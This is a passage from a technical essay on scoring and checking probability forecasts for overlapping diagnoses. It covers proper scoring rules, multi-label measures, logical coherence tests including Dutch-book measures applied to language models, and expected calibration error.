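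An evaluator can correct this by multiplying each hypothesis's score by a weight. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) prove that a weighted sum of proper scores is still proper if no weight is negative. If every weight is above zero, an advisor must still report every marginal honestly to minimize the expected total. With a weight of 19 for the clot and 1 for everything else, the best report for the clot is still 0.05. The weights only change how much errors on each hypothesis count when the hospital compares advisors.

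The weights must not depend on the outcome, however. In the earlier example, missing a clot was 19 times as harmful as a needless test. It might seem natural to multiply the Brier penalty by 19 whenever the patient turns out to have a clot, and by 1 otherwise. With a belief p and a report q, the expected penalty becomes

19p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²,

which is lowest at q = 19p / (19p + 1 − p). For a belief of 0.05, the best report would be 0.95 / 1.90 = 0.50, which is ten times too high.

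*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of models that predict clinical conditions, shows a similar effect. The models' Brier scores were much worse for conditions that patients had than for conditions they didn't. Giving more weight in training to the conditions patients had narrowed the gap, but made the scores for absent conditions and the overall score worse. The original gap is weak evidence of miscalibration, because even an advisor that correctly gives every patient a 0.05 chance of a clot will have an average penalty of 0.90 among patients with a clot and 0.0025 among the rest.

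The threshold for acting, rather than the reported probability, should account for the difference in harm between misses and false alarms. Silva Filho and colleagues point out that calibrated probabilities make this easy, because a doctor can change the threshold when the harms change without adjusting the model. For example, the advisor reports a 0.05 probability of a clot, and the doctor decides that this is high enough to test.

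Other proper scores treat the two kinds of error differently. MacKay describes one for earthquakes that gives a forecaster 1 − q for a forecast of q, and adds the natural logarithm of q if an earthquake happens. A forecaster who wrongly calls an earthquake certain scores 0 instead of 1, while one who wrongly calls it impossible has an infinite loss. Raising the forecast from one in a million to one in ten lowers the score without an earthquake from about 1 to 0.9, but reduces the extra loss if one happens from 13.8 to 2.3. The honest forecast still has the highest expected score. A score like this might suit conditions that are rare and dangerous to miss.

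### Scoring the combinations

The expected total depends only on the marginals, so knowing how the conditions occur together does not improve it. The previous section listed four joint distributions with marginals of 0.60 and 0.50, in which the chance of both conditions ranged from 0.10 to 0.50. An advisor would report the same two numbers whichever distribution it used, and would therefore get the same total for any given patient.

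To distinguish between them, an evaluator can treat the four combinations as one question with four possible answers. Exactly one combination is true, so the usual scores apply. The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the combination that occurred. The Brier score, in its original form, adds the squared differences over all four. If the advisor's beliefs are correct, the expected penalties are:

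| Reported joint distribution | Chance of both | Summed Brier for the marginals | Log for the combinations | Brier for the combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's beliefs | 0.40 | 0.490 | 1.280 | 0.70 |
| Independent | 0.30 | 0.490 | 1.366 | 0.74 |
| Least overlap | 0.10 | 0.490 | Infinite | 1.06 |
| Most overlap | 0.50 | 0.490 | Infinite | 0.74 |

The true distribution has an expected log penalty of −(0.40 ln 0.40 + 0.20 ln 0.20 + 0.10 ln 0.10 + 0.30 ln 0.30) = 1.280. Assuming independence gives the four combinations probabilities of 0.30, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.20, and raises the expected penalty by 0.086. A difference of this size would reach twice its standard error after about 85 patients like this one. The two extreme distributions each give probability 0 to a combination that can occur, so their expected log penalties are infinite. Under the Brier score, "most overlap" ties with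 independence because they are equally far from the truth in opposite directions.

The independence guess has the same log penalty, 1.366, as the two honest marginals scored separately. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains that this is because adding logarithms is the same as taking the logarithm of a product, and the product of the marginals is the probability of the combination if the events are independent. An evaluator who adds up log scores is in effect scoring the joint distribution that assumes independence. The extra 0.086 is the advisor's penalty for not reporting the link between the conditions.

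An advisor can also get credit for that link by reporting the marginal probability of heart failure and the two conditional probabilities of pneumonia, 0.67 and 0.25. The expected log penalties are 0.673 for the heart failure forecast and 0.607 for whichever pneumonia forecast applies, which add up to the same 1.280.

*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) shows that a total score built from parts in this way is strictly proper for the joint distribution if the score for each part is strictly proper and the parts together determine the joint distribution. With two hypotheses, the marginals and a "none of these" entry meet these requirements. An advisor that assumes independence would give "none of these" 0.20 instead of 0.30, which adds 0.01 to its expected Brier total. With three or more hypotheses, the same entries still encourage honest probabilities for each condition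 and for whether to keep looking, but they don't determine the probability of every combination.

The difference between the Brier and log scores is also more noticeable when scoring combinations. MacKay compares two forecasts of a football match. The first gives 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and the second gives 55%, 45% and 0%. If the team wins, the first forecast gets the better Brier score, even though it gave the win a lower probability, because it spread the rest more evenly over the other two outcomes. MacKay finds this unsatisfactory, though the problem doesn't arise when there are only two outcomes. The log score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that happened, and *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* notes that it is essentially the only proper score with this property.

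### Scores for a short list of combinations

Resin designed scores for the shorter reports described earlier, which list only the most likely combinations and split the remaining probability equally among the others. Resin calls this equal split padding, and the evaluator applies the Brier or log score to the padded distribution. For the breathless patient, the expected penalties are:

| Report | Padded Brier | Padded log |
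|---|---|---|
| "Both", stated as certain | 1.200 | Infinite |
| "Both" at 0.40 | 0.720 | 1.332 |
| "Both" at 0.40, "neither" at 0.30 | 0.705 | 1.297 |
| All four combinations | 0.700 | 1.280 |

Resin proves that, among lists of a given length, the one that names the most likely combinations with their true probabilities has the best expected score. Adding the next most likely combination never makes the expected score worse. This lets an evaluator compare advisors that give lists of different lengths.

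The paper's example has five possible outcomes with probabilities of 0.50, 0.44, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01. Predicting the most likely outcome with certainty gives an expected Brier penalty of 1. Giving that outcome its true probability of 0.50 lowers the penalty to 0.688, and adding the second outcome's probability lowers it to 0.587. Adding the last three lowers it only to 0.586.

The padded log score is more sensitive than the padded Brier score to outcomes missing from the list. If one outcome has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.01, a list with just the first has a Brier penalty 0.4% above the minimum, but a log penalty 25% above it. Resin therefore recommends the Brier version for comparing lists of different lengths.

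If advisors can list unlikely combinations, they can sometimes score better by leaving out a likelier one. Suppose four combinations have probabilities of 0.50, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10. A list of the top two leaves 0.30 for the others, which padding splits into 0.15 each. A list of the first and last leaves 0.40, which padding splits into the correct 0.20 each, so the wrong list scores better. Resin prevents this by removing any entry whose probability is below the share that each unlisted combination would get, scoring what remains, and adding a small penalty.

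Padding a medical top list can also overstate the probability of rare diseases. Suppose an advisor considers ten conditions, and its three most likely combinations have a total probability of 0.60. Padding spreads the remaining 0.40 evenly over the other 1,021 combinations, and each condition is present in about half of them. A rare disease that appears in none of the three listed combinations would then have an implied marginal of about 0.20. A top list is therefore best used alongside the marginals. Resin left tests on real predictions to future work.

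### Scores from weather forecasting

Meteorologists often forecast several related quantities at once, such as the wind at many sites. Pic and colleagues note that scores for one quantity at a time can't show whether a forecast gets the relationships between the quantities right. The energy score and the variogram score can be used to check this. Both are usually applied to continuous quantities, but they also work for yes-or-no hypotheses.

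For the energy score, the evaluator writes each outcome as a point. A patient with both conditions is (1, 1), one with only heart failure is (1, 0), and so on. The evaluator then draws imaginary patients X and X′ from the advisor's joint distribution and compares them with the real patient y:

energy score = E‖X − y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖.

The first term is the average distance from an imaginary patient to the real one. The second is half the average distance between two imaginary patients, which offsets the penalty for a forecast whose spread reflects real uncertainty. The score is strictly proper, so only the true joint distribution has the lowest expected score. For the breathless patient, that score is 0.408, compared with 0.420 for the guess that assumes independence.

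The energy score penalizes errors in the marginals more than errors in the link. Suppose an advisor gives the right probability for pneumonia but wrongly gives heart failure 0.40, reporting 0.30 for both, 0.10 for heart failure only, 0.20 for pneumonia only and 0.40 for neither. Each of the four numbers is off by 0.10, just as in the independence guess, and the Brier score for the combinations is 0.74 in both cases. But this error raises the expected energy score to 0.436, more than twice the increase caused by ignoring the link. Pic and colleagues report the same weakness in weather research, where the energy score responded more to errors in the mean than to errors in dependence and became less discriminating as the number of quantities grew. If the evaluator squares the distances, the energy score becomes the summed Brier score for the marginals, and the link has no effect on it.

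The variogram score is based on the differences between pairs of quantities. For two yes-or-no hypotheses, the absolute difference is 1 if exactly one is true and 0 otherwise. The score is therefore a constant multiple of the Brier score for the statement "this patient has exactly one of the two conditions". The advisor gives that statement a probability of 0.30, for an expected Brier penalty of 0.21. Under the independence guess, the probability is 0.50 and the expected penalty rises to 0.25.

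*Evaluating the Discrimination Ability of Proper Multivariate Scoring Rules* (2021) explains that the variogram score is proper but not strictly proper, because it depends only on these differences. An advisor that moves 0.10 from "both" to "neither" lowers both marginals by 0.10 but leaves the chance of "exactly one" at 0.30, so its score doesn't change. The score would be the same even if the advisor gave "both" a probability of 0 and "neither" 0.70.

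The variogram score is more sensitive than the energy score to errors in dependence, according to *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022). *Multivariate Forecasting Evaluation* (2019) repeated an earlier test and again found that the energy score responded poorly to such errors, while the variogram score changed by about 25%. These results come from continuous quantities, so the figures may not carry over to lists of diagnoses.

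The two scores are most useful for long lists, where scoring every combination is impractical. An evaluator could add the Brier scores for the marginals to variogram terms for the pairs that affect treatment. For two hypotheses this sum is strictly proper, since the marginals and the chance of "exactly one" determine the probabilities of all four combinations. Pic and colleagues also prove that a proper score applied to any summary of the outcome, such as the number of conditions present, is still proper.

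### Measures that use sets and rankings

Much research on predicting several labels at once doesn't score probabilities at all. The model names a set of labels, or ranks them, and the evaluator compares this with the true set. Dembczyński, Waegeman and colleagues (2012), in *On label dependence and loss minimization in multi-label classification*, show that the common measures reward different answers:

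| Measure | What it counts | Best answer | For the breathless patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-set accuracy | Whether the whole set is right | The most likely combination | Both conditions |
| Hamming loss | The fraction of labels that are wrong | Every hypothesis with a marginal above 0.50 | Heart failure, with pneumonia a tie |
| Rank loss | Pairs in which a false hypothesis is ranked above a true one | Hypotheses in order of their marginals | Heart failure, then pneumonia |
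| F1 | Twice the number of labels shared by the two sets, divided by their combined size | No simple rule | Both conditions |
| Jaccard index | Labels in both sets, divided by labels in either | No simple rule | Both conditions |

None of these measures elicits probabilities, because many different beliefs lead to the same best answer. Under Hamming loss, an advisor that gives the two conditions probabilities of 0.60 and 0.51 would answer yes to both, as would one that gives them 0.99 and 0.98, so both would receive the same loss. Normalising the marginals doesn't change rank loss, because dividing them all by the same number preserves their order.

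A small change in beliefs can also make the best answer under Hamming loss differ from the answer most likely to be exactly right. Suppose the chance of pneumonia alone falls from 0.10 to 0.09 and the chance of neither rises to 0.31. The marginal probability of pneumonia is now 0.49, so the best answer under Hamming loss is heart failure alone. That answer has a 20% chance of being exactly right, compared with 40% for "both".

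Dembczyński and colleagues prove that the best answers for Hamming loss and exact-set accuracy coincide if the labels are independent given what is known about the case, or if one combination has a probability of at least 0.5. Otherwise, the best answer for Hamming loss can have an exact-set error rate almost 0.5 above the minimum. The best answer for exact-set accuracy can have a Hamming loss that is also well above the minimum. With m > 3 labels, the excess can approach (m − 2)/(m + 2), which is 0.67 for ten labels. These are worst cases, and typical differences may be much smaller.

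F1 can favour an answer that is certain to be incomplete. In Resin's example, label 1 is always true, along with exactly one of labels 2 to 5. The combination {1, 2} has probability 0.28, and {1, 3}, {1, 4} and {1, 5} have 0.24 each. Naming {1, 2} gives an expected F1 of 0.64. Naming only label 1, which is never the full set, gives 0.67. Resin therefore considers it questionable to judge the same answers by both exact-set accuracy and F1, as researchers often do.

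These measures still make sense when someone has to act on a set, such as a list of tests to order. An advisor with a full joint distribution can work out the best set for any of them, but F1 requires less information. Dembczyński and colleagues cite a method that uses m² + 1 numbers for m labels, so ten labels require 101 numbers instead of a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. *Optimizing the F-Measure in Multi-Label Classification* contrasts methods like this, which start from a probability model and then choose a set, with methods that train a model to maximise F1 directly. Starting from probabilities lets the user switch to another measure later, but nobody can recover the probabilities from a set chosen to do well on F1.

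## Logical consistency between the reported probabilities

A score needs outcomes, and a hospital may wait weeks to learn which conditions a patient had. Evaluators can check much sooner whether an advisor's probabilities contradict each other. A set of probabilities is coherent if all of them could come from one joint distribution. Probabilities for overlapping hypotheses needn't add up to 100%, but they must still meet other constraints:

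| Constraint | For the breathless patient |
|---|---|
| A narrow claim is no likelier than a broader claim that includes it | Bacterial pneumonia can have at most 0.50 |
| A claim and its negation add up to 1 | Heart failure 0.60, no heart failure 0.40 |
| P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 0.60 + 0.50 = 0.70 + 0.40 |
| P(A) × P(B if A) = P(A and B) | 0.60 × 0.67 = 0.40 |
| P(B) = P(A) × P(B if A) + P(not A) × P(B if not A) | 0.50 = 0.60 × 0.67 + 0.40 × 0.25 |

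The identity for "or" and "and" restates the earlier correction for double counting.

None of these constraints applies to the two marginals alone. Heart failure and pneumonia can occur in any combination, so any two numbers between 0 and 1 are coherent, including 0.95 and 0.95 or the normalised shares, 0.545 and 0.455. A contradiction can appear only if the advisor also reports something that connects the two conditions. If it reported the shares together with 0.70 for "at least one" and 0.40 for "both", the shares would sum to 1.00 and the other two probabilities to 1.10, but the identity requires these sums to be equal. An evaluator therefore can't check a list of marginals for consistency unless some of the hypotheses are nested or exclude each other.

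### Coherent reports as mixtures of truth patterns

Suppose the advisor gives probabilities for three claims: "heart failure", "pneumonia" and "both". Write 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. There are eight ways to fill in three ones and zeros, but only four are logically possible, since "both" must be true exactly when the other two are. The advisor's report is an average of these four truth patterns, weighted by its beliefs:

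0.40 × (1, 1, 1) + 0.20 × (1, 0, 0) + 0.10 × (0, 1, 0) + 0.30 × (0, 0, 0) = (0.60, 0.50, 0.40).

The weights are the joint distribution. Predd and colleagues prove that a report is coherent exactly when it is a mixture of this kind, a result they credit to the statistician Bruno de Finetti.

On a graph, the truth patterns are corners and the coherent reports fill the space between them. For heart failure and pneumonia, all four patterns are possible, so the coherent reports fill a square. For pneumonia and bacterial pneumonia, the corner for bacterial pneumonia without pneumonia is impossible, which leaves a triangle. If exactly one of two hypotheses must be true, only two corners remain, and the coherent reports form the line between them, where the probabilities add up to 1.

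### The domination theorem

Predd and colleagues prove that every incoherent report has a coherent alternative with a lower total penalty in every possible case. The theorem requires a finite list of events, a total penalty that is the sum of the penalties for each event, and a strictly proper scoring rule that is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in a report never makes the penalty jump. The Brier and log scores both qualify. Predd and colleagues also prove that, for any coherent report, no other report does at least as well in every case.

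Their example has two events, where E can't happen without F, just as a patient can't have bacterial pneumonia without pneumonia. One forecast gives E 0.95 and F 0.55, which is incoherent. Another gives E 0.60 and F 0.90. The table shows their Brier penalties, along with those of the coherent report closest to the incoherent one:

| What happens | Incoherent: E 0.95, F 0.55 | Coherent: E 0.60, F 0.90 | Closest coherent: E 0.75, F 0.75 |
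|---|---|---|---|
| E and F | 0.205 | 0.170 | 0.125 |
| F only | 1.105 | 0.370 | 0.625 |
| Neither | 1.205 | 1.170 | 1.125 |

Both coherent reports have a lower penalty than the incoherent one in every row, but not all coherent reports do. For example, if both events happen, a coherent report of 0.10 and 0.20 has a penalty of 1.45.

The proof is easiest to see with the Brier score, where the total penalty is the squared distance between the report and the truth pattern that occurs. Call the incoherent report f and the closest coherent report g. Draw a line through g at right angles to the segment from f to g. Every coherent report lies on this line or beyond it, because otherwise some mixture would be closer to f than g is. The angle at g between f and any truth pattern v is therefore at least 90 degrees, so by Pythagoras's theorem

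‖f − v‖² ≥ ‖g − v‖² + ‖f − g‖².

Replacing f with g lowers the penalty by at least the squared distance between them. In the example, this distance is 0.20² + 0.20² = 0.08, and the reductions are 0.08, 0.48 and 0.08. The same inequality holds for other continuous, strictly proper scores, with the squared distance replaced by a generalised distance called a Bregman divergence.

Under a strictly proper score, no other report can score at least as well as a coherent one in every case. A coherent report is what someone who believes the matching joint distribution would honestly give. If another report scored at least as well in every case, that person would expect it to score at least as well on average, but a strictly proper score gives the honest report a better expected score than any other.

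Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane extend the theorem to conditional forecasts in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*. In *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, Pruss (2021) describes proofs for penalties that aren't sums and identifies the weakest condition that can replace continuity.

### Measuring incoherence as a guaranteed profit

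De Finetti also defined coherence through betting. Suppose an advisor must buy or sell bets at prices equal to its probabilities, so a bet that pays 1 if the patient has heart failure costs 0.60. The probabilities are coherent if and only if no one can choose a set of bets that makes the advisor lose money whatever happens. Such a set is called a Dutch book.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use the largest guaranteed profit as a measure of incoherence. They calculate it with a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that computers can solve exactly. The program finds the stakes b that make the profit t as large as possible, subject to

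Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every possible outcome j, and Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i is true in outcome j and 0 otherwise. A negative stake is a bet against the event. Limiting the total stake to 1 keeps the profit finite. The maximum profit also equals the distance from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent set of probabilities, where distance is the largest change to any one probability.

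In one example, a model forecast a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in units of its recent standard deviation. It gave a probability of 0.4000 to a return between −1 and 0, 0.3833 to one between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 to one between −1 and 1. The two narrow ranges make up the wide one, but their probabilities add to only 0.7833. At prices equal to these probabilities, a bettor could buy a third of a bet on each narrow range for 0.2611 in total and sell a third of a bet on the wide range for 0.2722. The payouts always cancel, leaving a profit of 0.0111. Raising both narrow probabilities by 0.0111 and lowering the wide one by the same amount would remove the contradiction.

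The same method works when hypotheses overlap, as in the earlier contradictory report of 0.60 for heart failure, 0.50 for pneumonia and 0.05 for "both". A bettor sells a third of a bet on each condition and buys a third of a bet on "both", collecting a net 0.35. The bettor never pays out more than 0.333, so the guaranteed profit is 0.017.

Andrews and Sarkar tested 15 models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on 100 combinations of a stock and a date in late 2025. The models saw the previous 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and answered 14 questions about the next day, each in a separate session. The mean profit guaranteed by betting against a model's answers ranged from 0.002 per unit staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. On average, at least one of Mistral's answers would have to change by about 20 percentage points to make the set coherent. More coherent models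 tended to be more accurate, with a rank correlation of 0.91, but average Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, and some models' training data may have included the outcomes.

The study's closest case to overlapping diagnoses involved two stocks, whose returns can fall into any combination of ranges. Asking GPT-OSS-120B about joint events as well as each stock separately raised its mean profit by 0.0024, more than its entire profit in the basic test. Because adding questions can never lower this measure, Andrews and Sarkar also kept the number of questions at eight and varied how closely the events were linked. Incoherence was higher when the events were more closely linked, by about 0.001 for two stocks and 0.002 for two days.

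How the questions were asked also affected coherence. An irrelevant note, such as the user's gut feeling that the probability was about 70%, could increase GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence about tenfold. Random variation explained little of the incoherence in the basic test, since 95% of answers were identical across five runs. Asking all 14 questions together reduced incoherence almost to the level of rounding error. This suggests an advisor should produce its whole list in one answer, though the evidence comes from one model and one kind of forecast.

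### Negations and question formats

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) used simpler checks to compare two systems. TypeSafe's Jev returns probabilities for yes/no and multiple-choice questions and doesn't write text, while Qwen3.8-27B is an open-weight language model. Each of the 160 test items had three possible labels, exactly one of which applied. In 100 of the items, the labels were that one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each label X, Li and colleagues asked whether the label was X, whether it was not X, and whether it was one of the other two. They also asked one multiple-choice question per item.

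| Check | Coherent value | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap between P(X) + P(not X) and 1 | 0 | 0.064 | 0.293 |
| Average sum of the three probabilities for "the label is X" | 1 | 1.14 | 0.71 |
| Average difference between yes/no and multiple-choice probabilities | 0 | 0.091 | 0.131 |

The Qwen figures use the probability the model gave to "yes" as the first word of its answer. On this measure, Qwen rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. The negation gap fell to 0.122 when Qwen wrote out its probabilities, so part of the incoherence came from how Li and colleagues obtained the numbers. Jev's negation gap was about five times what they would expect from random variation between repeated requests. Putting all the questions for an item in one request made GPT-OSS-120B more coherent, but not Jev.

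The negation check works the same way for overlapping hypotheses, but the sum check does not. Jev's total of 1.14 is an error only because exactly one label applied. People who judge exclusive possibilities one at a time often produce totals above 1 too. For two overlapping conditions, reports of 0.60 and 0.50, which total 1.10, could be correct, or the advisor could have overstated both by 0.05. Only outcomes or further questions could reveal that bias.

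A multiple-choice question with "heart failure" and "pneumonia" as options forces the probabilities to add up to 1, so even a coherent advisor would give different numbers than in separate yes/no questions. An evaluator could instead offer four options ("both", "heart failure only", "pneumonia only" and "neither"), add the probabilities of the first two, and compare the sum with the probability from the yes/no question about heart failure.

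### Earlier checks and CoherenceBench

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) developed ten checks, including all the constraints in the first table. They tested older models, such as GPT-4o and o1-mini, on questions about future events. They counted a contradiction as a failure if it was at least as serious as giving a probability of 0.50 to a claim and 0.60 to its negation. On questions from forecasting platforms, o1-mini failed 58% of the negation checks and 65% of the checks of P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B).

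Their main measure was also a guaranteed profit, but with logarithmic payoffs, which make it more sensitive to contradictions near 0 and 1. It rates probabilities of 0.89 for a claim and 0.01 for its negation as more than five times as bad as 0.50 and 0.60, although both totals miss 1 by 0.10. Andrews and Sarkar's measure rates the two errors equally. Like the log score, the logarithmic version may be better suited to lists that include rare but dangerous conditions.

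Paleka and colleagues found that more consistent forecasters generally had better Brier scores. Overall correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.85, depending on the questions and the measure. Correlations were 0.69 to 0.92 for the check that P(A) × P(B if A) equals P(A and B). They were only 0.02 to 0.25 for the "or" and "and" identity, so failing the check most specific to overlapping hypotheses was a poor guide to a forecaster's accuracy.

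*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) presents a set of tests known as CoherenceBench. One test uses questions that take two steps, such as finding a film's director and then the director's birthplace. Once it has the answer to the first step, a model should be at least as confident about the second step as about the whole question. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen model violated this rule on 31% of questions when Matta and colleagues measured its confidence by how often 16 sampled answers agreed, but on only 4.9% when the model stated its confidence in words.

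The stated confidences were nearly all close to 1, and a set of ones easily satisfies rules such as 1 = 1 × 1, so the lower figure isn't a sign of better reasoning. On a separate set of factual questions, the sum of the stated confidences for different answers differed from 1 by an average of 5.06. This was a contradiction because each question had only one right answer, whereas a large total could be correct for questions with several acceptable answers. The 31% also needs some caution, because agreement between samples may not reflect what the model would accept as its probability. Matta and colleagues acknowledge that a violation could come from either the model's beliefs or the method of measuring them.

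### Coherent reports can be wrong

Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is coherent. The shortcut of treating heart failure and pneumonia as independent is coherent too. It gives 0.30 for "both" and 0.80 for "at least one", which satisfy every constraint, since 0.60 + 0.50 = 0.80 + 0.30. These figures leave out the link between the conditions, an error that only a comparison with outcomes can detect.

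An advisor can also pass every negation check by giving 0.50 to each claim and its negation, but those answers convey nothing about the patient. Mohammad and Hasan, in *Coherence Under Commitment*, call this kind of coherence vacuous and recommend measuring decisiveness alongside consistency. Asking about combinations makes it harder to pass this way. If the advisor gave 0.50 to heart failure, pneumonia, "both" and "neither", "at least one" would also have to be 0.50. These answers would satisfy the identity, but they would imply that the patient has either both conditions or neither, which further questions could expose.

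### Repairing an incoherent report

The domination theorem suggests replacing an incoherent report with the closest coherent one. If the advisor reports 0.60 for heart failure, 0.50 for pneumonia and 0.05 for both, the closest coherent report under the Brier score is about 0.583, 0.483 and 0.067. This lowers the total penalty by at least 0.0008 whatever the patient has. If the correct probabilities are 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40, the expected total penalty falls by 0.011. In that case only the number for "both" was wrong, but the repair changes all three, so the forecasts for heart failure and pneumonia become slightly worse.

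A repair can therefore guarantee a better total Brier score, but not a better probability for the condition a doctor cares about. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) proves that no method can guarantee an improvement on a single question without using outcomes. The original probability for that question might already be right, and then any change would make its expected Brier score worse.

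This may help explain why experiments disagree. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) applied a repair of this kind to four models, using four of the checks from Paleka and colleagues, and reduced the mean Brier score from 0.2197 to 0.2076, or 5.5%. Paleka and colleagues had built a forecaster that asked a model several related questions, removed the contradictions and returned the corrected answer to one of them. The correction made the forecaster more consistent on the checks it used, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other checks. The theorem does not cover a single answer taken from a corrected set.

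The guaranteed gains from making probabilities coherent are usually small. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models' answers were almost never exactly coherent, but the typical adjustment needed per probability was only 1.5 percentage points for questions about city locations and 5.2 for medical indications. An adjustment of 5.2 points is guaranteed to reduce the Brier score by only about 0.003 per forecast. The best repair also depends on the score. *Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) shows that one repair can improve every score in a broad family only under restrictive conditions.

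Other ways of forcing answers to agree can do more harm. Joy (2026), in *Do System One Decisions Add Up?*, had Jev and another system, Laya, sort customer requests into 150 specific types. Joy then recalculated the probability of each type by multiplying the probability of its broad category by the probability of the type within that category. This lowered Jev's accuracy from 91.0% to 68.1% but raised Laya's from 23.1% to 44.4%. In one case, Jev classified a request for help with an electricity bill as "pay bill" with complete confidence. Its most probable broad category was "utility", but the dataset filed the request under "banking", so the recalculated probability of the right answer was zero. The contradiction was a useful warning that the category names were ambiguous, but it didn't show which of Jev's answers to trust.

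A repair must also use the right constraints. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* reduces overconfidence by asking a model for its confidence in several alternative claims and dividing by the total. That makes sense if only one of the claims can be true, but for overlapping hypotheses it only produces shares that add up to 1. Moving the two marginals to the closest pair that adds up to 1, 0.55 and 0.45, has the same flaw. The Brier total improves from 0.61 to 0.505 if the patient has neither condition, but worsens from 0.41 to 0.505 if the patient has both. The theorem's guarantee no longer holds because this repair treats having both conditions as impossible.

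## Checking calibration when several hypotheses can be true

An advisor's probabilities can be coherent and still be wrong, so an evaluator has to compare them with outcomes. The most common comparison is a calibration check. When several hypotheses can be true, the evaluator can check all the probabilities together, each hypothesis separately, or the probability that at least one hypothesis on the list is true, and an advisor can pass one of these checks and fail another.

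### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises calibration in one number. The evaluator sorts predictions into bins by their stated probability, often ten bins of equal width. In each bin, the evaluator compares the average stated probability with the fraction of predictions that came true. ECE is the average gap, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

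ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) |oₘ − sₘ|.

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, sₘ is the average stated probability in the bin and oₘ is the observed frequency. Suppose an advisor assigns a 0.30 probability of heart failure to each of 50 patients and a 0.60 probability to each of another 50. If 10 patients in the first group and 35 in the second have heart failure, the observed frequencies are 0.20 and 0.70. Each differs from the stated probability by 0.10, so the ECE is 0.10.

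The ECE depends on how the forecasts are binned. If one wide bin held all 100 patients, the average forecast would be 0.45 and 45 patients would have heart failure, so the ECE would be zero. Silva Filho and colleagues show a similar loss of detail when they merge the ten bins of the 1920 rain forecasts into two.

Bins with few predictions cause the opposite problem. If an advisor correctly gives 10 patients a 0.50 chance of having a condition, exactly five will have it only about a quarter of the time, and the gap between the predicted and observed rates will average 0.12. With 100 patients, the average gap falls to 0.04. ECE counts only the size of each gap, so these chance differences don't cancel out between bins. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that the number of bins that minimizes bias grows with the sample size.

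### Pooling all the hypotheses

The simplest way to apply ECE to a list of hypotheses is to put the predictions for all of them into the same bins. According to Henning and colleagues, *Dynamic Correlation Learning and Regularization for Multi-Label Confidence Calibration* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) and *Towards Calibrated Multi-label Deep Neural Networks* (Cheng and Vasconcelos, 2024) both did this for image recognition.

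Pooling can hide large errors. Suppose an advisor gives each of 100 patients a 0.60 chance of heart failure and a 0.60 chance of pneumonia:

| | Stated probability | Patients with the condition | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.60 | 80 of 100 | 0.80 |
| Pneumonia | 0.60 | 40 of 100 | 0.40 |
| Pooled | 0.60 | 120 of 200 | 0.60 |

The pooled ECE is zero, although both forecasts are wrong by 0.20. A correction fitted to the pooled data couldn't help, because it would have to change every 0.60 in the same way.

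Errors in opposite directions also occur in real systems. *Uncertainty Calibration of Multi-Label Bird Sound Classifiers* (Schwinger, McEwen and colleagues, 2025) tested four models on recordings in which several species can sing at once. On one dataset, overconfident bins added 6.5 percentage points to the ECE of one model, AudioProtoPNet, and underconfident bins added 7.7, for a total of 14.2. A measure that let the two kinds of error cancel came to −1.2.

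Combining data from different places can also hide errors. Another model, Perch v2, had an ECE between 1.4 and 22.5 points on the individual datasets, but only 0.9 when Schwinger and colleagues combined all the recordings. This is probably because many species occur in only some of the places, so combining the data adds many recordings in which a species is absent and the model correctly gives it almost no chance. Overconfidence on some datasets can't have cancelled out underconfidence on others, because the model was underconfident on all of them.

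### Checking each hypothesis separately

A label-wise check calculates a separate ECE for each hypothesis and often averages the results. In the example above, both hypotheses have an ECE of 0.20, so the average is also 0.20.

Long lists make this check harder, because most hypotheses are false in most cases and many are easy to reject. The hospital notes that Henning and colleagues used have about 16 codes each, out of a possible 8,930, so more than 99.8% of the predictions are about codes that don't apply. The easy negatives can hide errors in the few predictions that matter. In *Labels in Extremes*, Ullah and Zhang (2024) give the example of a model that chooses from nearly 4,000 labels for legal documents. Its ECE was 0.05 percentage points over all labels, but 9.25 points for the five labels it ranked highest in each document.

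Neither of the usual ways of choosing bins solves the problem. Suppose an advisor estimates the chance of a blood clot in the lung for 10,000 patients:

| Stated probability | Patients | Patients with a clot | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9,500 | 95 | 0.01 |
| 0.60 | 200 | 180 | 0.90 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 210 | 0.70 |

The advisor's high forecasts are wrong by 0.20 or 0.30, but they have only 5% of the weight with fixed-width bins. The ECE is therefore 0.02 × 0.30 + 0.03 × 0.20 = 0.012.

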